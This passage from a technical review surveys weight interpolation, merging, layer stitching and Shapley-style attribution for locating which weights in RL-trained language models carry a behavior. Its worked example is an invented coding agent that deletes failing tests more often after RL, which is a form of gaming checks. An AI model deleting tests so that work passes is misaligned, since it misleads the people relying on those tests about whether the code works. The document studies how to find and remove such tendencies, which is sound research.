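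The method requires a second training run that differs from the first only in how strongly it encourages the unwanted behavior. One agentic run of the 32B model took about 16 hours on 256 GPUs. Even a well-matched pair may not isolate a single trait, as the rise in wrong answers shows. Extrapolation can also fail sooner with other pairs. When Zheng and colleagues mixed a model trained to succeed on its first attempt with one trained to succeed at least once in eight, the mixtures at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 both performed worse than the trained models, on first attempts and over 100 attempts.

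### Scaling up an update from its base model

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, scaled the weight update that turns a base model into its RL-trained version. They used released Qwen3 models, which had already been post-trained to answer in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes long reasoning, then an end-of-thinking marker, then its answer. In non-thinking mode, the prompt supplies an empty, closed thinking block, and the model answers directly.

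The team trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, all in non-thinking mode. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" increased from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The team argues that much of the gain comes from "thinking leakage", in which RL reactivates the reasoning habits of thinking mode instead of teaching new ones. To test this, they multiplied the update by factors above 1.

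| α | Accuracy | Average tokens | Answers that finished | Answers with end-of-thinking marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 10,500 | 97% | 6% |
| 2 | 69% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 72% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% |
| 4 | 61% | 24,700 | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 42% | 28,400 | 34% | 41% |

The best score, 72%, is just short of the 74% that the original model reaches in thinking mode. The marker is stronger evidence than the score that the scaled models learned more than to reason at greater length, because it closes a thinking block they never opened. The prompt had already closed the thinking block, the reward did not depend on the marker, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. Yet 443 answers from the scaled models contain it, each exactly once and typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode.

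The apparent ceiling at 74% is less certain. With two answers per problem, the margin of error is about 7 points. The team also chose the best α on the same problems, which inflates the scaled model's score. On the other hand, 18% of the answers at α = 3 reached the 32,768-token limit, and some of those might have been correct with a higher limit.

An update saved after only 15 training steps gave 19% accuracy at α = 1, hardly better than no training, but 68% at α = 7. Much of the useful direction was therefore already present after 15 steps. However, the scaled early update was nearly twice as large as the 67-step update at α = 2, which reached a similar accuracy of 69%. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models. Restricting the changes to one fixed direction per weight matrix kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, and the distance moved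 along that direction grew almost linearly during training. The paper's method uses the first 125 steps to predict the weights at step 500 or 1,000. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tests similar forecasts on checkpoints of DeepScaleR.

Up to a point, increasing α resembles more training. It may also reveal tendencies too weak to see in the trained model. The end-of-thinking marker never appeared at α = 1 but appeared in half of the answers at α = 3.

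### What the update changes inside the model

Zhu, Liu and colleagues also looked for the change in the 8B model's internal vectors. They gave the original model the same text in both modes and picked eight directions in each layer that capture the difference. Then, as the RL-trained model wrote answers, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values for the same text. This removed 75% of the gain from RL. The reverse swap gave the original model half of the gain.

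| Directions exchanged in each layer | Share of gain removed from RL model | Share of gain given to original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the most overall variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

Each figure rests on 180 answers and has a wide margin of error, but the mode-related directions clearly matter most.

The two modes differ only in the empty thinking block, whose four tokens can affect the answer only through attention. About 90% of the attention heads give the block less than 1% of their attention. When the team hid the block from the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original model's internal state moved 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Hiding it from randomly chosen heads moved the state 3% of the way. RL seems to act through the same heads. Copying the output of one head in layer 18 from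 the RL-trained model into the original reproduced 44% of RL's shift towards thinking mode. The percentages for all the tested heads sum to 250%, so they aren't shares of a whole.

None of this means that RL stored its changes in those heads or directions. Over 99% of the shift in the vectors came from the original weights responding to altered inputs, and less than 1% came directly from the weight changes in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Removing the part of the update that writes into the eight mode-related directions left accuracy at 43.5%, compared with 43.1% for the full update. Dividing the update by module had a larger effect:

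| Part of the update applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9% |
| Only output and feed-forward "down" matrices | 25.0% |
| Only query, key, value, "gate" and "up" matrices | 34.3% |
| All except the eight strongest singular directions of the update | 31.5% |
| All | 43.1% |

The matrices that read from the residual stream carry more of the gain than those that write to it, but neither group is enough alone. So a behavior can be easy to find in a model's internal vectors and still depend on weight changes spread across much of the network.

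The training signal may explain the leakage. When the original model answered the same question several times, its correct answers looked slightly more like thinking-mode text than its wrong ones did. One GRPO step based on such answers moved the model's internal state 0.75% of the way towards thinking mode. A step with the rewards shuffled within each group of answers moved it slightly the other way. If all 67 steps had the same effect as the first, they would cover 50% of the distance, close to the measured figure of about 55%. Later steps may have different effects, so the close match may be partly luck.

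### Merging models from separate runs

Averaging two models trained from the same base gives θ_base + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the models' updates. This scales each update to α = 0.5 and adds half of the other. The merged model can therefore lose some of one model's skill because that model's update was halved, because the other update interferes, or both.

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found that RL models merge badly. Two mathematics models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.5% and 80.1% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. A model made by averaging the two solved 63.0%, less than the base model's 71.5%. When two SFT models with the same base were averaged, the result solved 71.9%, slightly more than the better of the two. The researchers attribute the RL models' failure to updates that point in nearly unrelated directions and form separate, fragile "shortcuts".

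Some of their scores look unreliable. They list DeepCoder at 57% on MATH but 5% on the much easier GSM8K, so the grading probably missed many of its answers. Averaging DeepScaleR with one model also gave the same scores on both benchmarks, to two decimal places, as averaging it with another.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and merged the models in pairs. Plain averaging, which halves each model's update, lowered the SFT models' performance by 22% and the RL models' by 17%. With three more elaborate merging methods, the losses were 18% to 19% for SFT and 7% to 8% for RL. Much of the RL models' loss under plain averaging came from logic puzzles, where scores fell by 56%, compared with 2% to 6% on the other tasks.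 Halving the update may account for much of that loss.

Merging can work well for agents too. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined RL-trained specialists on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The merged agent did about as well as one trained on all the tasks together, although a difference of one or two tasks would have been too small to detect. The specialists' updates were also nearly orthogonal, so merging can work even when the updates point in unrelated directions. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), however, argues that the standard methods are poorly suited to combining agents trained for coding, tool use and long-context memory.

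On balance, RL models seem to merge at least as well as SFT models when their training is otherwise matched. Updates from separate runs can often coexist in one set of weights, which is mildly encouraging for attempts to separate behaviors. But a skill and a disposition learned in the same run may be much harder to separate than two skills learned in different runs.

### When half a change rounds to all or nothing

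Storing a mixed model in bf16 can easily distort it, because RL often moves a weight by only one or two bf16 grid values and the format can't represent a fraction of a step. Suppose RL moves a weight from 0.020020 to the next grid value, 0.020142. Half of that update would put the weight at 0.020081, which bf16 has to round. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last fraction bit is 0, so this weight returns to its base value. A weight that started one grid value higher and moved up one step would keep its whole change.

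The table shows how many steps of change survive storage in bf16.

| Change made by RL | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Every one-step change disappears at α = 0.4 and returns in full at α = 0.6. A series of bf16 models can thus show a sudden change in behavior near α = 0.5 that comes from the number format rather than the network. At exactly 0.5, about half of the one-step changes survive, so the total change is about right, but each weight is off by as much as the intended change. These errors may do little harm, since Ren and colleagues found that random changes as large as those from merging barely affected a model's performance. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the losses that Wu and colleagues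 saw, although they handled all their models in bf16.

Calculating, storing and running the mixed model in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem, because they divide each bf16 step into 65,536 smaller ones, but they take twice the memory. If the update is a LoRA adapter, the software can instead keep it separate and scale its output while the model runs. Using a different α for each layer does not help, since a layer at α = 0.4 still loses its one-step changes. Layer stitching works because every α is 0 or 1, so each weight keeps its value from one of the two models.

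## How can partial interpolation show which weights carry a behavior?

With partial interpolation, an experimenter can vary one part of the RL update at a time, run each mixed model and count how often the behavior occurs. Uniform interpolation can't show which part is responsible because it scales the whole update by the same α. Partial interpolation requires no further training, only the weights from before and after RL and a reliable way to measure the behavior. Interpreting the results is harder, because the parts of a network depend on one another and a damaged model can look like a well-behaved one.

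### Splitting the update

The experimenter begins by splitting the update into G groups that add up to the whole:

Δ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_G

Each mixed model then has its own set of α values:

θ = θ_base + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_GΔ_G

For each mixture, the experimenter measures both the behavior of interest and the skill that RL was meant to teach. There are several ways to form the groups:

| Split by | Example of one group | What the comparison can show |
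|---|---|---|
| Layer block | All changes in layers 9 to 17 | At what depth the behavior depends on RL |
| Module type | All changes to value matrices | Which kind of computation matters |
| Magnitude band | The tenth of the weights that moved furthest | Whether a few large changes outweigh many small ones |
| Singular direction | The eight strongest directions of each matrix's update | Whether a few coordinated patterns are enough |

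The singular directions here come from the update, not the original matrix. Each one changes nearly every weight in its matrix, so a group of them usually moves a weight by a fraction of a bf16 grid step. Those mixtures therefore need 32-bit numbers. The other three splits can safely use bf16 as long as every α is 0 or 1.

### Insertion, removal and cutpoints

Two tests cover the simplest cases. If B is the rate at which a model shows the behavior, then for a group g:

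insertion effect = B(θ_base + Δ_g) − B(θ_base)

removal effect = B(θ_RL) − B(θ_RL − Δ_g)

Inserting a group's changes tests whether they can produce the behavior without the rest of the update, while removing them tests whether the trained model's behavior depends on them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used insertion to study how models follow instructions such as writing only in capital letters. They copied one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its pretrained version. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the copied weights closed:

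share recovered = (F_mixed − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

F measures how closely an internal vector matches a direction associated with obeying the instruction. The team chose this measure because scores based on generated text were often unstable. Counting episodes is a noisier but more direct way to measure an agent's dispositions.

A cutpoint sweep applies the same idea to depth. The mixed model takes its first k layers from the RL model and the rest from the base model. As the experimenter raises k from 0 to the total number of layers, the behavior rate moves from the base model's to the RL model's, and each step shows how much one layer changes the rate when all earlier layers already come from the RL model. A sweep that starts from the last layer instead shows each layer's effect when all later layers already come from the RL model.

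The two curves can differ because the trained layers receive different inputs in each sweep. In the forward sweep, each trained layer receives the same input as in the full RL model, because every layer before it is also trained. In the reverse sweep, the trained layers receive vectors from untrained ones. Zheng and colleagues ran both sweeps on a 64-layer model, with cutpoints at 0, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64, to compare their lenient and strict programming rewards. They also swapped only blocks of middle layers, since a sweep that changes the middle also changes one end.

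### A worked example

In an invented example, a coding agent deletes failing tests in 10% of episodes before RL and 50% after. The experimenter splits the weight update into the middle layers and all the other weights, then builds two mixed models, each with only one part of the update applied.

| | Rest of the network from base | Rest of the network from RL |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers from base | 10% | 20% |
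| Middle layers from RL | 35% | 50% |

Inserting the middle layers' update into the base model raises the rate from 10% to 35%, an effect of 25 points. Removing it from the RL model lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, an effect of 30 points. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

50 − 35 − 20 + 10 = 5 points

The middle layers' changes therefore have a slightly larger effect when the rest of the network has changed as well.

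In the same table, the effects for the rest of the network are 10 points for insertion and 15 for removal. RL raised the rate by 40 points in total. The two insertion effects add up to only 35 because they leave out the interaction between the two groups of weights, and the two removal effects add up to 45 because they count it twice. Averaging insertion and removal for each group gives 27.5 points for the middle layers and 12.5 for the rest, which add up to 40.

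### Sharing the credit among several groups

That average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. With more than two groups, it averages a group's effect over every order in which the experimenter could add the groups to the base model. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the formula for the features of an input. Applied to parts of an update, it reads:

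φ_g = Σ_S [ |S|! (G − |S| − 1)! / G! ] × [ B(S and g) − B(S) ]

S runs over every set of groups that leaves out g, and B(S) is the base model's behavior rate after adding the updates in S. With three groups, insertion and removal each get a weight of one third, and the two cases in between get one sixth each. The rule is attractive here because the credits always add up to the full difference from the baseline, a property that *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes.

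Calculating Shapley values exactly for G groups of layers requires all 2^G combinations. Three groups require only eight models, and Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, built all eight from the early, middle and late thirds of an SFT model and its RL-trained successor. Building every combination of 64 separate layers is impossible, so the experimenter has to sample some of the orders in which the layers can be swapped. The forward and reverse cutpoint sweeps are two such orders, and averaging a layer's step in both gives a rough estimate of its Shapley value.

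*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) deleted whole layers to estimate their Shapley values. Performance falls to random guessing when many layers are missing, so the paper deleted at most four at a time. Restoring layers to their base weights avoids this problem, because restoring all of them gives the base model, which still works.

Shapley values can hide the fact that a developer most needs. Here are two more invented cases, each with two groups, A and B:

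| | Base | A only | B only | Both | Insertion of A | Removal of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior needs both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Either is enough | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The Shapley value is 20 points in both cases, but restoring A eliminates the whole increase if the behavior needs both groups and has no effect if either group alone is enough. To reduce a behavior, it therefore helps to look at the removal effect first, and to test removing groups together if removing them one at a time does little.

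Cases like these occur in real models. Sun and colleagues found that removing certain attention heads sharply reduced instruction following, but inserting the same heads into the base model recovered little of it. They also found sets of neurons where no single one accounted for the behavior, but disabling a fairly small number made it collapse.

### When effects add up

For a small enough update, the interaction nearly disappears. A Taylor expansion shows why. Writing M for the middle layers and R for the rest of the network, the behavior rate after adding both updates is approximately:

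B(θ_base) + ∇B·Δ_M + ∇B·Δ_R + ½Δ_MᵀHΔ_M + ½Δ_RᵀHΔ_R + Δ_MᵀHΔ_R

∇B is the slope of the behavior rate with respect to each weight, and H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Only the last term involves both groups, so it equals the interaction to this order of approximation. Halving every weight change halves the two slope terms but cuts the last term to a quarter.

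The cross term comes from multiplying the changes in two successive layers. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by 1, and training raises both factors to 1.01. For an input of 1, the output grows by 0.0201, of which 0.01 comes from each layer's change alone and only 0.0001 from the cross term. If training had raised both factors to 2, the output would have grown by 3, with 1 from each layer's change alone and 1 from the cross term.

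RL updates are usually small, so their effects inside the network may be nearly additive. The behavior rate can still show a large interaction, because it is often a steep function of those internal effects. Suppose the agent that decides 50 times whether to continue has two groups of weights that each supply half of RL's effect on every decision, measured in log-odds. Either group alone raises the agent's chance of reaching the end from 0.5% to 19%, and both together raise it to about 61%. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by more than 22 percentage points, even though the groups' effects on each decision are exactly additive in log-odds.

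The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the coding example, the interaction is +5 percentage points but −0.19 in log-odds. If the two effects had added up in log-odds, the RL model would have deleted tests in about 55% of episodes instead of 50%. A small interaction in either direction is therefore poor evidence that two groups of weights work together.

The slope terms can also be used to estimate a group's insertion effect, by multiplying each weight's change by its slope and adding up the products within the group. One gradient calculation is enough for every group. Sun and colleagues compared this estimate with real insertions. The estimated top 20 heads included about two thirds of the 20 most important ones in models of three sizes. For the 1,000 most important neurons, the overlap fell from 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 49% in the 13-billion-parameter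 one. Testing every neuron of the larger model by insertion took about 20 days of computing, while the estimate took 28 seconds. The estimate is a sensible way to choose candidates, which then need to be tested with real swaps.

### Controls

The behavior rate can drop after a removal for several reasons other than the one being tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends combining several kinds of evidence before concluding that part of a network is responsible for a behavior. Restoring the part should bring the behavior back, disabling it should remove it, the effect should carry over to new examples, and the same intervention on unrelated parts should do little.

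Group size is the simplest confounder. If the middle layers in the coding example held half of the update, an even spread would give them 20 of the 40 points, so 27.5 would be only moderately more than their share. If they held a third, their share would be about 13. A fair test compares the chosen group with random groups of layers that have about as many weights and about the same update norm ‖Δ_g‖. Luck alone would give the chosen group a larger effect than all of 19 such random groups one time in 20.

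General damage is a more serious problem for studies of unwanted behavior. An agent that can no longer write a valid command deletes no tests. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, took several precautions when stitching checkpoints to find out how later training had changed models' judgments of whether a text was AI-written:

- Laubrock confirmed that the two checkpoints' internal vectors were similar enough for layers of one to follow layers of the other.
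- Every stitched model had to predict 40 ordinary texts, which would expose a general loss of ability.
- The same stitches also ran on a control task that both original models handled alike, where any change would point to damage.
- With none or all of the layers exchanged, the stitched model should behave like one of the originals. In 15 of 16 cases, its score for telling the two kinds of text apart was within 0.05 of the original's.

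Some mixed models score outside the range of the two models they combine. In one family that Li and colleagues tested, a hybrid scored 79 on reasoning, while the SFT and RL models scored 60 and 62. This result could reflect a real interaction or a noisy test, and it is hard to tell which without margins of error.

The baseline is still uniform interpolation at the same level of skill. Suppose the agent in the coding example solved 40% of its tasks before RL and 60% after, and that both skill and test deletion change linearly with α when the whole update shrinks. Restoring the middle layers cuts deletions to 20% of episodes. If the agent still solves 55% of its tasks, the removal is a clear success, because uniform interpolation at that skill level (α = 0.75) would leave deletions at 40%. If it solves only 45%, the removal is no better than uniform interpolation at α = 0.25, which gives the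 same skill and deletion rate.

Finally, the tests used to select a group give a biased estimate of its effect. Suppose restoring any one of 64 layers made no difference, and the experimenter ran 770 episodes for each. The lowest of the 64 measured rates would still typically be about 4 points below the true rate, by chance. Measuring the selected group again on a fresh set of tasks removes this bias.

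### How many episodes it takes

The figure of 770 comes from the usual formula for comparing two rates. Near 50%, where the noise is greatest, a 95% interval of ±5 points on the difference requires

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770

independent episodes for each model. The total grows quickly with the number of mixed models:

| Design | Models, including base and RL | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One group, inserted and removed | 4 | 3,080 |
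| All combinations of three groups | 8 | 6,160 |
| Four inner cutpoints, in both directions | 10 | 7,700 |
| Each of 64 layers, inserted and removed | 130 | 100,100 |

100,000 runs may be feasible for short questions. For agents that take dozens of steps per episode, it makes more sense to start with a few large blocks and subdivide only those with a clear effect.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects because they combine four noisy rates. With 770 episodes per model in the coding example, the margin of error would be about ±4 points for insertion, ±4.5 for removal, ±3 for the Shapley value and ±6 for the interaction. The middle layers' effect of 27.5 points would be well established, but the 5-point interaction could easily be zero.

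Giving every model the same tasks reduces noise in the comparison because differences in task difficulty largely cancel. But repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so ten attempts at each of 77 tasks can give a much less precise estimate than 770 separate tasks. Laubrock handled a similar problem by treating all texts derived from the same original as one unit when calculating margins of error.

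### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, carried insertion down to individual weights. They call the method grafting. A mask γ marks the weights that take their fine-tuned values:

θ(γ) = θ_base + γ ⊙ Δ

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, on 13 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task, copying fewer than 8,500 of the fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the total, into the original model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy without further training.

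To find the mask, the team started from the weights that had moved furthest, let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusted the entries for 100 steps to improve performance on the task. At this size, the optimized masks worked much better than masks made of the weights that had moved furthest, and better than random masks. How far a weight moved is therefore a weak guide to its importance.

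Grafting also reduced the overconfidence that fine-tuning had caused. On the tasks that compare two sentences, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13.2 points to 3.6, while accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.9%. This is an encouraging precedent for keeping a skill while dropping an unwanted side effect, although shrinking the whole update might also have reduced the overconfidence.

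These results come from training with plain SGD. After training with AdamW, the team found sparse grafts that worked well only if they had added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. Most RL runs use AdamW without such a penalty, so a behavior learned in RL may not fit into a few thousand weights. Searching for sparse grafts would be more promising after RL with SGD, which changes less than 0.2% of the stored weights.

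### A separate ratio for each part of the network

Lin and colleagues divided a 26-layer model into layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26, and used intermediate values of α to move one part at a time partway back towards its weights from before RLHF. Moving the first part back improved both the reward and the older skills that RLHF had weakened, whereas interpolating all layers equally improved one at the expense of the other. The pattern also appeared in models trained with PPO and DPO, although the main experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

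They suggest that early layers compute features that many tasks share, such as representations of words, so averaging two versions of those features could help both the old tasks and the new one. Their mathematical argument covers a simplified model with a single layer of features, so it is only a possible explanation for what happens in a transformer.

They then searched for the best α for every part at once. To keep the comparison with uniform interpolation fair, they held the average of the α values fixed:

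maximize reward(α₁, …, α_K), subject to (α₁ + … + α_K) / K = α

With three parts, the best combinations gave a better tradeoff between reward and older skills than any uniform α. With six or nine parts, the tradeoff was slightly worse than with three but still better than with uniform interpolation. At the same average α, using more parts raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, apparently because the search overfit to the reward.

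A developer could change the target of this search to minimize goal-directed behavior while holding skill fixed. The search could still overfit if it used enough separate α values, finding a model that behaves well on the tests used to select it but badly elsewhere.

### Does locating a behavior show where to edit it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues give a well-known reason to doubt that it does. They studied 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as which country a university is in. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies in internal vectors from a run without noise, layer by layer, to see where the answer returns. They also edited the feed-forward weights at various layers to make the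 model state a false answer.

Hase and colleagues found that the layers where tracing located a fact were no better for editing it than other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because the main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing shows where information passes through the network but does not show where best to intervene.

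Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. Earlier work had linked truthful answers in a 7-billion-parameter model to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit worked better on those heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

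Both objections largely don't apply to direct weight swaps. In a removal test, the experimenter makes the edit and observes the result, so there is no need to predict whether the edit will work. A swap also only transplants or undoes what training put at a location, whereas an optimized edit can build a new solution almost anywhere, much as RL can when it is restricted to one layer. Sun and colleagues found that copying weights and copying internal vectors identified largely different components, which fits the view that tracing and weight swaps measure different things.

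They also offer some evidence that swap results can guide later edits. They merged Llama 2 models that specialized in instructions, mathematics and code, and gave each specialist a larger α in the heads and neurons where its insertion score was higher. The merged models had the highest overall average score among the methods they compared. Shuffling the insertion scores among the components would help test whether this result depended on which components got a larger α.

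The objections apply again when an experimenter goes beyond the swap. If restoring layers 24 to 31 reduces a behavior, those layers aren't necessarily the best place for new training or a different kind of edit. A search over thousands of α values, or an optimized mask like the one used for grafting, also doesn't show where training put a behavior, because the search may have created a new solution instead of finding the one training produced.

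Even a clean swap can only locate the weights behind the change that RL made. In the coding example, the base model already deleted tests in 10% of episodes, and interpolating with any α between 0 and 1 can't show which weights cause that. The changed layers may also only trigger a tendency that pretraining built elsewhere in the network. Restoring those layers to their base weights would still reduce the behavior, but the tendency would remain, and a different prompt or further training might bring it out again.

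## Which layers carry the behaviors that have been tested?

Researchers looking for the layers behind a trained behavior have most often found them in the middle of the network, but there are clear exceptions. In one, SFT altered a judgment mainly through the first quarter of the layers. There is little evidence about RL itself, because only two studies have swapped RL-trained layers.

### A programming habit in the middle of a 64-layer model

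The most detailed result concerns the programming models that Zheng and colleagues trained with lenient and strict rewards, whose failed programs tend to be slow and wrong, respectively. The team subtracted the weights of one 64-layer model from those of the other and calculated each layer's share of the total squared difference:

share of layer ℓ = ‖δ_ℓ‖² / (‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ₆₃‖²)

Here δ_ℓ is the weight difference in layer ℓ. If the difference were spread evenly across the layers, each would hold 1.56% of it. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to that share, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Layers 0 and 1 were well below it.

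The effect on behavior was much less even across layers. Exchanging only the first 16 layers, or only the last 16, changed the number of timeouts on hard problems by fewer than six. When the team rechecked its timed-out programs, the most lenient models had 49 to 70 more timeouts than the strictest ones. If the stitching test used a similar number of programs, six is about a tenth of the full difference. Exchanging layers 24 to 31 produced about half of the difference, and exchanging layers 16 to 47 produced all of it or slightly more.

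| Layers exchanged | Share of all layers | Share of the difference in timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 and 48–63 | 50% | almost none |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | about half |
| 16–23 and 32–47 | 37.5% | the rest, if the effects add up |

The outer half of the network therefore holds nearly half of the weight difference but has almost no influence on this habit. Layers 24 to 31 have about four times the influence expected from their share of the difference.

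The layers probably changed by such similar amounts because AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, can move a layer that hardly affects the reward as far as one that affects it a lot. The size of a layer's change is therefore weak evidence of its causal importance. The changes were slightly larger in layers 24 to 36, which overlap with the most influential block, but the difference was too small to suggest that eight layers carry half of the effect.

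General damage is an unlikely explanation, because every stitched model solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, and wrong answers replaced timeouts just as they do in the trained models. The proportions are only approximate, since a count of around a hundred timeouts varies by several programs by chance. The true share for layers 24 to 31 could be well above or below half.

The stitched models all stayed on the same tradeoff between program speed and correctness as models made by uniformly interpolating between the two sets of weights, so finding the influential layers did not give developers a better tradeoff. Because both models had been through RL, the swaps also cannot show where RL put the programming skill the two models share.

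### Gains from RL in vision-language models

Li and colleagues compared SFT models with the RL models trained from them, which more directly addresses what RL changed. They used OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, three published training recipes for models that read images and text. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose language part has 28 layers. For each recipe, they tested every combination of early layers (0–9), middle layers (10–18) and late layers (19–27) from the SFT and RL checkpoints.

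Ordinary visual reasoning benchmarks mix several skills, so each skill was measured separately. A question counted toward the vision score only if the model answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place. For "vision-to-reasoning alignment", the model had to answer correctly both with the image and with a black image plus a written description of the original. Text-only mathematics problems tested reasoning alone. RL raised the vision score in one recipe and lowered it in the other two, so the comparison between regions is most useful for alignment and reasoning.

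Hybrids with early layers from the SFT model and all later layers from the RL model beat the SFT model in all three recipes, by 3 to 5 points on alignment and 1 to 4 on reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that RL's reliable contribution is in the middle and late layers. However, hybrids with early and middle layers from the RL model and late layers from the SFT model did just as well, gaining 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.3 for the first kind. The middle layers are the only ones that both kinds of hybrid take from the RL model.

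Because the scores cover all eight combinations, they are enough to calculate each region's Shapley value, its fair share of the difference between the SFT and RL models:

| Recipe and measure | SFT score | RL score | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, alignment | 55 | 61 | +1.7 | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| MMR1, alignment | 46 | 54 | +5.2 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| ReVisual-R1, alignment | 56 | 59 | −1.5 | +4.5 | 0.0 |
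| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | 78 | 78 | −3.0 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| MMR1, reasoning | 60 | 62 | +9.3 | −7.7 | +0.3 |
| ReVisual-R1, reasoning | 81 | 88 | +2.7 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The middle layers contribute most in three of the six rows, and the early layers contribute most on both measures in MMR1. The late layers never rank first except in a tie. Removal tests gave similar results for alignment. Restoring the middle layers of the RL model to their SFT weights lowered the score from 61 to 55 in OpenMMReasoner and from 59 to 51 in ReVisual-R1, erasing the whole gain in both, but raised it from 54 to 57 in MMR1.

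These numbers are noisy. All the scores are whole percentages, as they would be on a test of 100 questions. With tests that small, each score would have a margin of error of up to 10 points, and most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The results somewhat favor the middle layers but don't establish much about any single recipe.

The team also ran RL with one region frozen at a time, using the OpenMMReasoner recipe. (The scores are lower than in the merging experiment, even for the same SFT model, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful.)

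| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Full RL | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

When Li and colleagues froze the late layers, the model still matched full RL in reasoning and kept six of the eight points that full RL gained in alignment. These results contradict their claim that freezing the late layers eliminated the gains from RL. Freezing the middle layers did not lower the reasoning or alignment scores, but it lowered the vision score by 8 points. The comparison with full RL is only approximate, because the frozen runs used smaller batches and shorter answers than the original recipe, and there was no unfrozen run under the same conditions.

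Freezing and merging can reasonably disagree, because RL can teach the remaining layers much of what the frozen ones would otherwise have learned.

### A change in the first eight layers

Laubrock found a different pattern after SFT. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and the measure of success was d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

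AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. The function z converts that probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model performs at chance, and a negative d′ means it tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

The main test used 238 textbook summaries and the 32-layer model Apertus 1.5 8B. SFT lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.04, and swapping the first 8 layers had a large effect:

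| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ | AI text ranked above human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.43 | 62% |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 49% |
| Pretrained | SFT | 0.59 | 66% |
| SFT | Pretrained | −0.50 | 36% |

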